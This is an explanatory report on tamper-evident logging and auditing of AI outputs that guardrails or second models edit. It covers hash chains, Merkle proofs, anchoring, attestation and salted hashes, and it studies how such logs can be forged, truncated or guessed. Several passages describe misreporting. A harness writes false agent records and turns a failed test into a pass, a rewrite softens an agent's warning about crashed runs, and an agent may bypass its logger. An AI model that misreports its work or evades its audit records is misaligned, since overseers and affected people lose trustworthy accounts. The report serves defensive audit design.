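A duty not to destroy records therefore gives companies a reason to record as little as possible. Until California changed the law, such a duty did not reach Draft One's drafts because Axon had decided not to store them. OpenAI's zero data retention customers may have had good privacy reasons for their agreements, but the agreements also put their conversations outside the May 2025 order. A duty to create records closes that gap, but it also means storing private text about people who will never be in a dispute. Data protection law may limit how long a company can keep that text.

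Courts can sometimes order a company to save data it does not normally keep. In *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell*, a 2007 case in California, film studios sued a website that helped people find pirated films. The site did not log its users' requests, but the data passed briefly through its servers' memory. The court held that this data counted as electronically stored information and ordered the site to start saving it, but did not punish the site for failing to save earlier data. By the same reasoning, a court could order an AI company to start saving what its model writes before a filter runs, since that text also exists briefly in memory. Such an order would come only after someone had sued, so it would not recover the answer that started the dispute.

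## How can a log show that a stored output was changed?

Suppose the property company did store every version of its letter to the tenant. After the valve bursts on Wednesday, the tenant's lawyer asks for the file, and the company hands over a copy in which the model's output doesn't mention turning the heater off. The lawyer cannot tell whether the model wrote that text on Monday or an employee typed it on Wednesday night. A *tamper-evident log* lets people detect this kind of change but doesn't prevent it. The methods are older than chatbots, and recent systems for logging AI outputs mostly combine them in new ways.

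### Hashes and hash chains

A *hash function* calculates the hash, or fingerprint, of a text. SHA-256, which most of the recent systems use, produces a 32-byte hash for a text of any length. The same text always gives the same hash. All the methods below assume that nobody can find a *collision*, two different texts with the same hash. If the lawyer had a trustworthy copy of the hash from Monday, comparing it with the hash of the company's file would show whether the text had changed since then.

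One hash protects one text. A *hash chain* protects a series of entries and their order. To keep the chain short, suppose the company had not yet added its second model, so that only the guardrail and Dana Ruiz edited the letter. The log then has four entries, and each new hash covers both the current entry and the hash before it:

```
h_i = H(h_{i-1} || entry_i)
```

Here H is the hash function and || means joining two pieces of data end to end. The chain starts from a fixed value, h_0, that everyone knows. For the letter, this gives:

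```
h_1 = H(h_0 || original output)
h_2 = H(h_1 || guardrail's edit)
h_3 = H(h_2 || Ruiz's edit)
h_4 = H(h_3 || delivery to the tenant)
```

The last hash therefore depends on all four entries. The proof in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) works backward from the end. If two different logs of the same length ended in the same hash, two different inputs must have produced the same hash at some step, which would be a collision.

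Now suppose an insider wants to shift the blame from Ruiz to the software and rewrites the guardrail's entry to say that the guardrail deleted the warning. Whether anyone can detect this depends on what else the insider changes:

| What the insider changes | What someone checking the log finds |
|---|---|
| The guardrail's entry only | The entry no longer produces the stored h_2 |
| The guardrail's entry and h_2 | Ruiz's entry, joined to the new h_2, no longer produces the stored h_3 |
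| The guardrail's entry, h_2, h_3 and h_4 | Nothing wrong, unless someone outside the company kept the old h_4 |

The last attempt succeeds because the formula contains no secret. An insider who controls the server can alter Ruiz's entry to fit the new story, recalculate every hash from the guardrail's entry onward with the same public function, and save the results. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes a small library that records AI workflows in a hash chain and acknowledges this weakness. The library caught all 2,000 changes in Nakrani's tests, so none of them can have included a full recalculation. Recording took about 39 microseconds (millionths of a second) per event in a log of 100,000 events. At that speed, an insider could rebuild the entire log in about four seconds.

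The newest entry is the easiest to alter because no later hash depends on it. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) edited a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions. The hash chain alone exposed nine of the edits and missed the one to the final entry.

### Erasing old keys

Making each entry depend on a secret that no longer exists can stop an intruder from recalculating the chain. Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee called this property *forward integrity* in a 1997 report, *Forward Integrity for Secure Audit Logs*. As Xing, Li and colleagues (2026) summarize it in *VCT*, an intruder who steals the current key must not be able to undermine earlier entries.

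In a simple version, the company's logging program and an outside verifier start with the same secret key, which the verifier stores somewhere safe. For the first entry, the program uses the key to calculate a *tag*, a short code that only someone with the key can produce. It then puts the key through a one-way function to get the next key and erases the old one. It repeats this for every entry, or for every hour or day of entries.

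An intruder who breaks in on Wednesday finds Wednesday's key. Each key is computed from the previous one with a one-way function, so the intruder cannot work back to Monday's key or calculate a valid tag for a forged Monday entry. The verifier, who has the first key, can recreate all the others and check every tag.

*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a method that also keeps log entries secret. An attacker who takes over the machine can neither read the entries made before the break-in nor change or destroy them undetected. Secrecy matters for a store of original outputs because the store holds the phone numbers and other details that a guardrail removed.

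Forward integrity works well against hackers but much less well against the property company, which runs the program that is supposed to erase the keys. An insider who secretly copied the first key could derive every later key and forge any entry. The verifier could do the same, so it should have no stake in the dispute. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) fits this case better because it assumes that the organization keeping the log may be dishonest from the start, and requires it to keep proving to outsiders that it has not changed anything.

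### Proofs from a hash tree

Such proofs are impractical with a hash chain because the checker needs everything that came after the entry in question. Crosby and Wallach calculated that a chain would require about 800 megabytes for a random entry in a log of 80 million. Their prototype, which uses a *Merkle tree*, needed about 3 kilobytes. A Merkle tree combines hashes in pairs until only one is left.

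In this example, a log has eight entries. Entries 1 to 4 record four steps for the tenant's letter, including Ruiz's edit as entry 3, and entries 5 to 8 record the same steps for a neighbor's letter. In the table, "hash 1–4" means the hash that covers entries 1 to 4.

| Level | Hashes | Calculated from |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1–8 | Hashes 1–4 and 5–8, joined |
| Halves | 1–4, 5–8 | Two neighboring pairs, joined |
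| Pairs | 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 | Two neighboring entry hashes, joined |
| Entries | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | The entries themselves |

Changing Ruiz's edit changes hash 3, which in turn changes hashes 3–4, 1–4 and 1–8. The top hash therefore depends on every entry in the log, as h_4 did in the chain. Real systems also mark entry hashes and combined hashes differently, so that nobody can pass one off as the other.

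An *inclusion proof* shows that a particular entry is in the log. Suppose the lawyer has Ruiz's entry and a top hash that the company signed on Monday evening. The company supplies three more hashes: 4, 1–2 and 5–8. The lawyer then:

1. hashes Ruiz's entry to get hash 3
2. joins it to hash 4 and hashes the result to get hash 3–4
3. combines hashes 1–2 and 3–4 in the same way to get hash 1–4
4. combines hashes 1–4 and 5–8 to get hash 1–8, and compares it with the signed top hash.

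If they match, Ruiz's entry was in the log that the company signed for. The lawyer can't read anything about the neighbor's letter, because a single hash represents all four of its entries.

A *consistency proof* shows that a longer log still contains the shorter one unchanged. Suppose the company also signed a top hash on Monday at 4 p.m., when the log had six entries, by combining hashes 1–4 and 5–6. The company now supplies hashes 1–4, 5–6 and 7–8. The lawyer combines the first two and should get the 4 p.m. hash. The lawyer then combines 5–6 with 7–8, combines 1–4 with the result, and should get the evening hash. If someone altered Ruiz's entry between the two signings, hash 1–4 will have changed, and no single value for it can produce both signed hashes.

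These proofs stay small because each doubling of the log adds only one level to the tree. With 32-byte hashes, an inclusion proof needs:

| Entries in the log | Hashes in the proof | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 96 bytes |
| About a million (2^20) | 20 | 640 bytes |
| About a billion (2^30) | 30 | 960 bytes |

A complete proof is larger, since it also carries the entry and a signature, but it still fits easily in an email.

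Crosby and Wallach also use the tree to prove that a list of search results is complete. Entries can be flagged, and each combined hash is flagged if anything beneath it is. A single hash can therefore account for a whole branch that has no flags. If the company flagged every edit made by a person, an investigator could request all of those edits and verify that the company had left none out.

The insider can rebuild a tree as easily as a chain, so the protection comes from the signed top hashes that other people hold. In Crosby and Wallach's design, anyone who adds an entry receives the new top hash and must immediately pass it on to auditors, who demand consistency proofs. At least one auditor has to be honest, and every top hash needs some chance of an audit. If the company knows that nobody will ever check a particular top hash, it can change the entries it covers without being caught.

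### Giving the top hash to outsiders

The largest working example of such auditing protects websites. Browsers use certificates to check that they have reached, say, a bank's real site, but a careless or dishonest issuer can give a certificate to an impostor. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes public logs that anyone can audit and check for suspicious certificates. Browsers are eventually meant to refuse certificates that are missing from the logs, which would force issuers to record them all.

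Anyone who submits a certificate to a log gets back a signed timestamp, which works as a receipt. According to IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), a draft of the same standard, anyone who has seen the receipt can later demand an inclusion proof, and failure to supply one is evidence against the log. A tenant could hold a similar receipt for a letter, and the company would have to show the matching entry or explain its absence.

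Unlike certificates, letters to tenants are not public documents. Xing and colleagues argue that public auditing conflicts with the privacy of AI conversations for this reason. A company can avoid most of the conflict by keeping the entries private and publishing only the top hash. Giving a log's current hash to an outside party in this way is called *anchoring*. Crosby and Wallach suggested printing the hash in a newspaper. An electronic alternative is a *timestamping authority*, a service that signs a hash together with the date and time.

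Suppose the property company sends its top hash to a timestamping authority every midnight. Ruiz edits the letter on Monday afternoon, and the valve bursts on Wednesday. An insider who rewrites the log on Wednesday night gets a different top hash for Monday and has no Monday timestamp for it. But the insider could have changed Ruiz's entry undetected until midnight on Monday, so the time between timestamps limits how long an entry can be changed without detection.

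A company that plans ahead can also cheat by keeping two logs, one for tenants and another for regulators. Each is internally consistent, and a timestamping authority will sign any hash it receives, so both could carry a Monday timestamp. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested such forks. Their system detected none of them without anchoring, but detected all of them when it compared the forked log with top hashes from the original that were already on a public blockchain, a shared database that no single party can rewrite. This works because everyone looks up the company's one hash for Monday in the same place, which a public log can also provide.

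Most companies don't need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues, who built their system around one, write that unalterable storage is enough for internal audits, and that a transparency log or timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler when both sides have agreed on it beforehand. The blockchain is useful when the two sides have no such agreement. At the fees Bindschaedler and colleagues assumed, anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost about $6,885 on the main Ethereum network but $2.30 on a network built on top of it. At one event per second, the anchors would be 100 seconds apart.

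Anchoring protects only what was recorded in the log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) points out that even an anchored chain cannot reveal events that nobody recorded.

### One log entry for two versions

A log of edits has to tie the text before each edit to the text after it. Ruiz's entry could look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Letter and position | Letter 8841, entry 3 |
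| Time | Monday, 3:04 p.m. |
| Text before the edit | Hash of the guardrail's version |
| Text after the edit | Hash of the signed letter |
| Model | Name and version of the model that wrote the original output |
| Filter | Name and version of the guardrail, and its settings |
| Editor | Dana Ruiz, property manager |
| Reason | "Engineer booked for Thursday" |
| Previous entry | h_2 |
| Signature | The logging program's signature over all the fields above |

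Only the reason field depends on Ruiz's honesty, but she fills it in before anyone knows that the valve will burst. The guardrail's own entry would list the guardrail as the editor and the rule it applied as the reason.

The entry contains only hashes, so the company must store the texts separately. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, warns that hashing does not make easily guessed values confidential. If the guardrail's entry held a hash of only the phone number it removed, 555-0142, an employee could hash all ten million seven-digit numbers and find the match within seconds. The company can prevent this by adding a long random string to each text before hashing it, and storing that string with the text, away from the log.

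Storing two hashes per entry, rather than one, also makes it possible to detect edits missing from the log, because the "before" hash in each entry should equal the "after" hash in the previous one. Suppose the company later adds its second model and forgets to connect it to the log. The "after" hash in the guardrail's entry would come from a text containing "has failed", and the "before" hash in Ruiz's entry would come from one containing "may have failed". The hashes would differ, so the log would show that something had changed the text between the two entries, but not what had changed it.

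The tenant can also check the letter she received by hashing it and comparing the result with the delivery entry. This works only if both sides hash exactly the same bytes. A different line ending changes the hash, and so does an accented letter that two programs store in different ways. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore convert each entry, before hashing it, to a standard format with fixed rules for the order of fields and the form of numbers.

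A log needs more than a single chain of entries to record regenerated answers. In Xing and colleagues' system, each record covers a question, its answer, the model's configuration, the time and the hash of the previous record. When a user asks for another attempt, the system starts a new branch from the earlier point and keeps the old answer. A Merkle tree combines the ends of all the branches in a conversation, and another tree combines all of a user's conversations. If Draft One had worked this way, each of Officer Tully's three drafts would have had its own record.

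The user's device and the company's server then both sign the final top hash, so neither can replace the history alone or later deny having accepted it. If this method were applied to edited outputs, the tenant's phone could hold a signed top hash that covers the hash of the model's original answer, even if she isn't allowed to read that answer. If a court later ordered the company to produce the original, her lawyer could verify that the text hadn't changed since the hash was signed.

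### What the proposal for LLM audit trails adds

Ojewale and colleagues propose using the same kind of log that secures a letter's history to record the decisions behind the letter. In their design, small programs called emitters report events throughout the model's lifecycle. An append-only log stores these events in a hash chain, and auditors have tools to search and verify the log.

Their main addition is to record human decisions as separate log entries. When a manager approves a model for release, accepts a known risk or certifies that a dataset has the right license, the log records who decided, the reasons, what the decision covers and any conditions. These records are usually kept in emails and tickets. In the log they have a fixed place in the sequence, so an investigator could see whether the company approved the guardrail's settings before or after it started using them on tenants'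 letters. An industry could also add rules to the shared format, such as requiring an approval entry before every release.

The model, the guardrail and the letter-writing tool may come from three companies that do not want to share their logs. Under the proposal, each company could publish a signed reference to an entry in its own log, together with a few harmless details such as version numbers and hashes. The property company's log could then point to the guardrail supplier's record of the edit. An auditor could later confirm that the supplier had produced the right record without the supplier having to open the rest of its log.

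Ojewale and colleagues' open-source Python library lets developers add such logging with a few lines of code, but it would need some changes to handle edited outputs. Its common format has no separate fields for the text before and after an edit, so both hashes would have to go into a free-form "details" field. The component for live services records a hash of each request and each response. If the guardrail runs inside the service, that response is the filtered text, and the company would need another emitter directly after the model to capture the original output.

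Replaying a plain hash chain cannot rule out that an insider recalculated it or removed the last few entries. The paper therefore claims somewhat too much when it states that auditors can replay the chain to confirm that nobody has altered or cut short the log. It mentions signatures and outside timestamps, but only as options for stronger versions. Anchoring should be a basic requirement for a company that may end up in court against its own customers.

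### What logging costs

Cost is a weak excuse for not keeping such a log. Four of the recent projects measured how long it takes to record an entry:

| System | Typical time per entry | What the time includes |
|---|---|---|
| Nakrani | 22 microseconds | Hash chain (adding to a plain list took 0.24) |
| Kao | 28 microseconds | Hashes and a signature, in a record of fixed size |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | 48 microseconds | Chain, tree and preparation of anchors (plain logging took 20) |
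| Beshane, fast mode | 142 microseconds | Signed receipt, before the entry is safely on disk |
| Beshane, safe mode | 16,000 microseconds | Signed receipt, after the computer confirms that the entry is on disk |

The projects used different computers and recorded different things, so the table cannot show which design is fastest. The authors also tested their own software, mostly on artificial data. Beshane reports rebuilding one system because its released prototype did not reproduce the speeds given in an earlier paper. *Agent Flight Recorder* states in its summary that the full system "adds" about 48 microseconds, but its results show that this is the total and that the increase over plain logging is about 27 microseconds.

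Still, these problems hardly matter, because the measured times are so much shorter than the time a model needs. Nakrani puts a typical step in an AI workflow at tens to hundreds of milliseconds, at least several hundred times longer than adding an entry to the chain. Checking is also fast. *Fixed-Key Typed Audit Programs for Reinterpretation-Resistant, Post-Seal Claim-Local Auditing* (2026) reports that verifying the record of an AI agent's run took 0.47 milliseconds, while running the agent again took almost 17 seconds.

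The log adds proportionally more storage when the texts are short. Xing and colleagues report 0.9% extra for 21 kilobytes of conversation, and the agent study reports 16.9%. Ruiz's signed letter has only about 120 characters, and each entry in Bindschaedler and colleagues' system takes up 512 bytes, so the letter's four entries would need about 17 times as much space as the letter itself. The entries for a million such letters would still take up only about two gigabytes.

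The only large slowdown in the table comes from waiting for the disk. Computers normally hold new data in memory for a moment before writing it to permanent storage, and a crash in that moment erases it. If the company sends the letter before saving the log entry, the tenant could receive advice that the company has no record of. Beshane's system can wait until the computer confirms the write, and each receipt records whether it did. Waiting made an entry about 113 times slower and cut the system's capacity from about 27,000 entries per second to about 240.

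The property company should wait for each entry to be written to disk before sending the letter. The delay is only 16 milliseconds, and 240 entries per second is about 20 million a day. A single log at that rate could not record every edit for a large chatbot service, but the service could write many entries to disk together or divide the work among several logs, each with its own chain and anchors.

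## What can a tamper-evident log fail to show?

A log can pass every check in the last section and still mislead the tenant's lawyer, because those checks establish only that nobody has changed the entries since the company recorded them. The company could have recorded false entries or left something out.

### Recording the wrong text

Suppose the property company has its second model running again, and a programmer has to decide where the logger picks up the text that it will label "original output". The choice determines what the lawyer later reads as the model's own words:

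| Where the logger reads the text | What the log presents as the original |
|---|---|
| Directly after the model | The relief valve has failed, with the engineer's number |
| After the guardrail | The relief valve has failed, with {PHONE} in place of the number |
| After the second model | The relief valve may have failed, with {PHONE} in place of the number |

In the last row, the model appears to have hedged, but it actually gave a firm warning. The hashes, signatures and timestamps are all valid because they protect whatever text the logger received.

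*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a hash chain exposes a record that was false when it was written. The tests used AI agents, which are models that act through tools such as code editors. The software that runs an agent, called a harness, usually also writes the record of what the agent did. The researchers added a hash chain to one harness and made the harness write false records. It left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added a sentence the model never wrote in another 14, and the chain verified in all 28.

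A log can omit a model's output without anyone being dishonest. The researchers ran SWE-agent, a widely used harness, unmodified. It accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent several in one reply, or a call with an invalid argument, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This happened in 19 of 28 runs with one model. Reading the records carefully is a poor safeguard. When panels of three people looked for records that the researchers had altered, they flagged 37% of the altered ones and 10% of the untouched ones.

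A second record worked much better. It was made where text leaves the model, by a program the harness cannot control. Dai and colleagues looked for text that appeared in only one of the two records. Using rules they had fixed in advance, they caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 untouched records. The model's supplier had its own copies of all 708 calls from those runs, and every copy matched the second record exactly.

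The tenant's lawyer could use a supplier's copy in the same way. If it reads "has failed" and the company's "original output" reads "may have failed", the company logged the wrong text. But if the customer has a zero data retention agreement, there is no supplier's copy to compare. A record of the text as it leaves the model also can't show whether the model's input was accurate. In 11 runs, the researchers' modified harness changed a failed software test into a pass before the model saw the result, and the log of the model's traffic contained the false result. The test program's own exit code revealed the change each time.

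### What hardware attestation adds

When a company runs its own model, no supplier has a copy of the output, so outsiders have to trust the company's logger. Some processors can reduce the need for trust. They run a program inside a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed area of memory that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. Through *remote attestation*, the processor gives outsiders signed evidence of which program it loaded there.

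Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes using this when a public agency scores grant applications with AI. The agency wants to hide the model and scoring guide so that applicants can't write to please them. A rejected applicant may want proof that the agency used the approved ones. The design works like this:

1. The agency signs and publishes a list of hashes for the approved model, scoring guide, prompt template and software.
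2. When the sealed program starts, the processor hashes what it has loaded. It signs the result together with a fresh random number from the verifier, so that nobody can reuse an old report.
3. An independent verifier checks the signature and the random number, and compares the hashes with the published list.
4. The model scores the application inside the sealed area. Before the score leaves, the program hashes and signs it with a key that it created there for that session.

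If an employee raises a score afterward, the signature no longer matches. An auditor can confirm this without seeing the model or the scoring guide.

Attestation still requires trust that the chip maker protects its signing keys, that its firmware really seals the memory, and that the verifier is independent. Bicakci also sees a conflict of interest if the agency maintains the list of approved hashes itself. According to *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026), many systems fall short of step 2 because they measure the software that starts the machine but not the model. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) points out that attestation identifies the code but doesn't show that the code is any good. The hash is informative only if someone has audited the source code and others can rebuild the same program from it.

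Attestation can also protect the edited answer but not the original. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026), the signed evidence covers the user's question and the final answer. It proves that the answer went through a known guardrail, but it contains no trace of what the model wrote before the guardrail changed it. To protect the original as well, the sealed program would have to sign two hashes, one of the text before the guardrail and one of the text after.

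### Entries missing from the end

If an insider deletes the last two entries for the tenant's letter (Ruiz's edit and the delivery), the remaining two still produce h_1 and h_2, so the chain verifies even though it no longer shows that Ruiz edited the letter. Negi and Beshane (2026) acknowledge this gap in the logger for *PerceptFence*, their design for hiding private details from AI assistants that watch a shared screen. The logger's check accepts a log with the end cut off, and even an empty one.

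Numbering the entries reveals only gaps in the middle of the log. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls what AI agents may do, numbers every row of its log, and its checking program reports any break in the sequence, but a log that stops at entry 2 has no break. Whoever checks the log also needs its expected length, from a source the insider cannot reach. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes safety screening for AI-designed genomes, lets the person checking supply the latest hash and the number of entries from an outside copy.

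Anchors can carry the same information. *Verifiable AI Provenance (VAP) Framework and Legal AI Profile (LAP)* (Yamakawa, 2026), a draft submitted to the internet standards body IETF, has each anchor record how many events it covers and which came first and last. If Monday's anchor records four events and the company produces only two, two are missing. This doesn't protect entries added since the last anchor. In one system, studied in *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026), up to several hundred events at a time were waiting for the next signed checkpoint.

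### Events that nobody recorded

An anchor cannot count an entry that the company never made. Yamakawa's draft tries to expose such omissions by requiring two entries for every request to the AI, one when the request arrives and one for its outcome. The totals must then agree:

```
attempts = answers + refusals + errors
```

Each outcome must identify the attempt it belongs to, and each attempt must have exactly one outcome. Checking only that the numbers of attempts and outcomes are equal would miss an attempt with no outcome if another had two. Requests still in progress get a grace period, normally 60 seconds and never more than 300, after which the checker should treat a missing outcome as a violation.

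The rule could be extended to edited text by requiring a record of whether each original output was sent unchanged, edited and sent, or discarded. The two unused candidates for the tenant's letter would then need their own entries, as would the drafts that Officer Tully replaced.

The draft overstates its rule by calling it a "mathematical guarantee" against selective logging, because a company that records neither an attempt nor its outcome still has equal totals. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proves that no check of the company's own records can detect this omission. Suppose the company sends three letters and logs all three. Now suppose it also sends a fourth, improper letter and doesn't log it. The log is identical in both cases, so any method that reads only the log must give the same answer for both and be wrong about one.

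The remedy is for someone outside the company, such as a mail service, to keep a separate record at a point every letter must pass. In an example from the same paper, an agent's signed log shows three emails with attachments, while the mail gateway shows four. Comparing the two records proves that they disagree, but not why. The agent may have bypassed its own logger, an entry may have gone missing, or someone else may have sent the extra email from the agent's account.

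### A crash between sending and saving

Accidents can also leave a log incomplete, as when a server sends an answer and crashes before saving the entry. Beshane argues that this can happen in any design that releases an answer before storing its entry. Handing the entry to a background program doesn't solve the problem, and neither does cryptography. The server has to wait until the entry is on disk before it sends the answer.

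Shaw tested a system that approves or blocks AI agents' actions and saves each decision in a hash chain before it replies. In 70 runs, nearly all with a deliberate fault such as a crash, a frozen database or a full disk, clients sent 155,946 requests, and every decision that reached a client was in the log. Shaw then changed one setting so that the database confirmed entries before writing them to disk instead of after, and crashed it five more times. Those crashes erased seven decisions that clients had already received, at least one per crash, but all the chains still verified.

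Saving first causes the opposite error, though a less serious one. In the 70 runs, the log contained 287 decisions for requests that never got an answer. Another 4,548 decisions arrived more than two seconds after the request, when the client software would have stopped waiting. So an entry saved just before the company sends a letter doesn't prove that the tenant received it. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), another draft submitted to the IETF, would require two entries for high-risk actions that change something outside the system, one before the action and one after. If only the first exists, an investigator knows that delivery is uncertain.

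Entries in a log have to wait their turn because each needs its place in a single sequence. This limits how many entries one log can take. Beshane's safe mode handled about 240 a second whether one, four or eight workers were sending requests, but the typical wait grew from 4 to 16 to 32 milliseconds. Using separate logs eases the limit. On Shaw's laptop, four customers, each with their own log, together completed about three times as many decisions as one customer could.

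Streaming needs a different arrangement because the reader sees the beginning of an answer before the end exists. The application could save each portion before displaying it. Microsoft's default filter already holds portions back for checking, so the few extra milliseconds needed to save them would hardly matter.

The company must also decide what to do when the log is unavailable. Shaw's system can block the action, or allow it and save a marker on the client's side saying that no decision was recorded. Blocking is sensible for a refund, but if the action is warning a tenant to turn off a dangerous heater, it is better to send the warning and save the marker, because the tenant's safety matters more than a complete log.

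### Different logs for different auditors

If a company keeps one log for the tenant's lawyer and another for a housing regulator, the two readers can catch it by comparing top hashes. If one log is longer, they can ask the company for a consistency proof. If the company signed two different top hashes for its first 3,000 entries, the signatures prove that it kept two histories, but the comparison doesn't show which one is true.

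Auditors may never meet to compare top hashes, so it works better to have an outside *witness* do this routinely. The witness records the last top hash and entry count it saw, and signs a new top hash only after checking that the new log extends the old one. Auditors then reject any top hash without the witness's signature. A company could get auditors to accept both versions of the log only if the witness were dishonest or careless, and using several witnesses makes that harder. A witness would also notice if the company restored an old backup of the whole log, which Beshane's system cannot detect by itself.

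IETF's *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, also a draft, has an independent custodian keep the log. The company running the agent issues the records, and the custodian checks their order and looks for gaps before accepting them. This makes it much harder to maintain two versions, but the custodian still depends on the company to submit every record.

### Guessing what a redaction removed

A log can also reveal text that a guardrail removed. If the model's answer contained a ten-digit phone number, the company might publish the guardrail's version, with {PHONE} in place of the number, beside a hash of the original output so that anyone can check the original later. A stranger would then know all of the original except the ten digits. They could put 0000000000 in the gap, hash the full text and compare the result with the published hash, then try 0000000001, and so on until a match confirmed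 the number. There are 10^10 possibilities, so at a billion hashes a second the search would take at most ten seconds.

Hashing the whole answer instead of just the number therefore does not protect the number when the rest of the answer is public. Removing more details slows the search, but not always enough. If the guardrail also removed a date of birth, trying every date in a century, about 36,500 of them, would extend the search to a little over four days. The same method can confirm a suspicion about wording, since anyone who thinks the original said "has failed" can hash that version and check whether it matches the logged hash.

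Sharif's draft has this weakness. It offers an optional "content fingerprint", a plain hash of the full content before any redaction, and recommends keeping it even after someone has had the content erased. The draft says the hash "cannot be reversed to recover the original data". That is true, but an outsider can still guess the redacted words, hash the completed text and check whether the hashes match. The risk grows with how much of the content the outsider already knows, and a redacted copy shows nearly all of it.

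The remedy is the long random string that the company adds to each text before hashing it, here called r:

```
published hash = H(r || original output)
```

If r is 32 bytes long, it has 2^256 possible values, so the stranger can no longer test a guess about the phone number. An auditor who is allowed to see the original receives r with it and recalculates the hash. The company cannot substitute a different text later, because it would need to find a collision, meaning another text and random value with the same hash. The random value must stay secret. Programmers often call it a salt, but password salts are usually stored beside the hashes, and storing r that way would let the stranger test guesses again.

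Yamakawa's draft requires secrets of at least 32 bytes, stored apart from the hashed data, but it allows one secret for all of a customer's records. For easily guessed fields, it requires HMAC, a hash calculated with a secret key, to protect them if the secret leaks. This doesn't work, because the key is the same secret, and a thief who has it can still test guesses. A fresh random value for each text is safer, since a leak then exposes only one text. Each log entry also needs its own random value, because an inclusion proof includes hashes of neighboring entries.

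Each text should keep the same random value wherever its hash appears. Otherwise the "after" hash in the guardrail's entry would not match the "before" hash in the next one, and the log would wrongly appear to be missing an edit. The company can give the tenant the random value for her signed letter, so that she can check the letter against the log, and withhold the value for the original output.

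## Do these rules suit AI systems that rewrite their own answers?

The records rules fit some automatic edits much better than others. A person edits and signs a hospital or police draft, whereas many AI products use software to edit answers that nobody signs. An answer can also go through several versions before anyone reads it, and developers disagree about whether to keep the earlier ones.

### What guardrails do to an answer

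A guardrail has more options than passing or blocking a text. Netresearch's *ADR-085* (2026), a design document for software that connects websites to language models, lists five verdicts:

- *Allow*: the user gets the model's text.
- *Redact*: the software masks part of the text and shows the rest.
- *Retry*: the software asks the model again, once, and checks the new answer.
- *Require approval*: the software holds the text until a person decides.
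- *Deny*: the user gets an error instead of the text.

Guardrails AI's *Use on_fail actions* describes similar choices in a library that developers add to their own programs. By default, the library records the failed check but lets the text through. Its automatic fixes can remove much more than a phone number. According to Guardrails AI, one check deletes every sentence it flags as made up by the model.

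Other tools replace the faulty passage. Microsoft offers a correction feature that marks passages the source material does not support, can explain what is wrong with them, and rewrites them in real time. Amazon's equivalent can repeat the process several times. AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application* describes a check that translates an answer into logical statements and compares them with a company's rules. Suppose an employee asks about parental leave and the model answers "Yes, you are eligible", but the rules require a year of full-time work:

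1. The check finds that the answer is true for some employees and false for others, and returns the missing conditions.
2. The company's application puts the answer, the finding and the rules into a new prompt and asks the model to rewrite the answer.
3. The check examines the rewrite. The loop continues until a version passes or the application reaches its limit, typically two to five rounds.
4. If no version passes, the application shows the best one with a warning or falls back on a standard message.

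An answer that is rewritten five times has six versions, including the original. Even a version that passes the check can contain an unchecked statement, because the result covers only the claims that the software could translate. If the developer forgets to mark the text for checking, some of Amazon's interfaces skip the check without reporting an error.

### A second model that repairs replies

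In *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (October 2026), Jiang, Tan and colleagues measured how well automatic rewriting works. They studied the replies that AI agents send when they finish a piece of work. Eight models each worked on four research and business projects for a scripted client. The client could see its own messages and files and the agent's replies, but not the agent's searches, tests and notes.

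A reply failed if it was in the wrong language, if it did not answer the request, or if the client could not understand it from what the client had seen. For example, one reply cited "R07", the number the agent's literature search had given a paper. A *reader model* in the client's position judged the replies by writing down the questions it needed answered and looking for passages that answered them. Of 480 replies, 54% failed.

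The researchers then took 256 points at which an agent had replied and gave a second model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the request, the original reply and the *work record*, which contains the agent's tool calls and their results. The second model rewrote each reply once. A separate checker model compared both versions with the work record:

| Measure | Original reply | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Share of replies that failed | 0.52 | 0.36 |
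| Factual errors per reply | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| Key results left out per reply | 0.68 | 0.59 |

The improvement was not universal. Replies from the GLM model failed at a rate of 0.59 both before and after rewriting.

Five people judged the original and rewritten replies at 83 of the points, each seeing only one version of any reply and not knowing that another existed. The share who failed the reply fell from 0.52 for the originals to 0.32 for the rewrites. This is good evidence that the rewrites were easier to use, but not that they were more accurate, because the judges never saw the work record. The error counts come from the checker model alone, and by its count the rewrites still averaged more than one error or omission each.

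The averages do not show where those errors came from. Suppose the work record shows that 17 of 20 files passed a test, but the rewrite lists all 20 as passing. If the original also had 20, the agent made the mistake and the second model missed it, but if the original had 17, the second model introduced it. Someone with the rewrite and the work record could see that the number is wrong, but would need the original to know which model to fix.

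The original also matters because the second model was told to output only the revised message, so it did not list or explain its changes. An edit record could name the model and the time of the edit, but readers could find out what changed only by comparing the revised message with the original.

Rewrites can also soften warnings, which is another reason to compare them with the originals. The checker model listed problems that a reply hid or played down, but the study did not count them as errors. If an agent wrote "three runs crashed, so this result is unreliable" and the rewrite called the result "promising", the work record would show the crashes, but only the original would show that the agent had reported them honestly.

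Rewriting also seems to have made some replies worse. At 10 of the 83 points that people judged, the reader model passed the original and failed the rewrite. It did the opposite at 21, and in total it failed 42 originals and 31 rewrites. Some of the 10 are probably misjudgments, since the reader model's verdict differed from that of the majority of human judges on about a fifth of these replies. A company that stored only rewrites could not find such cases or tell whether its second model was helping.

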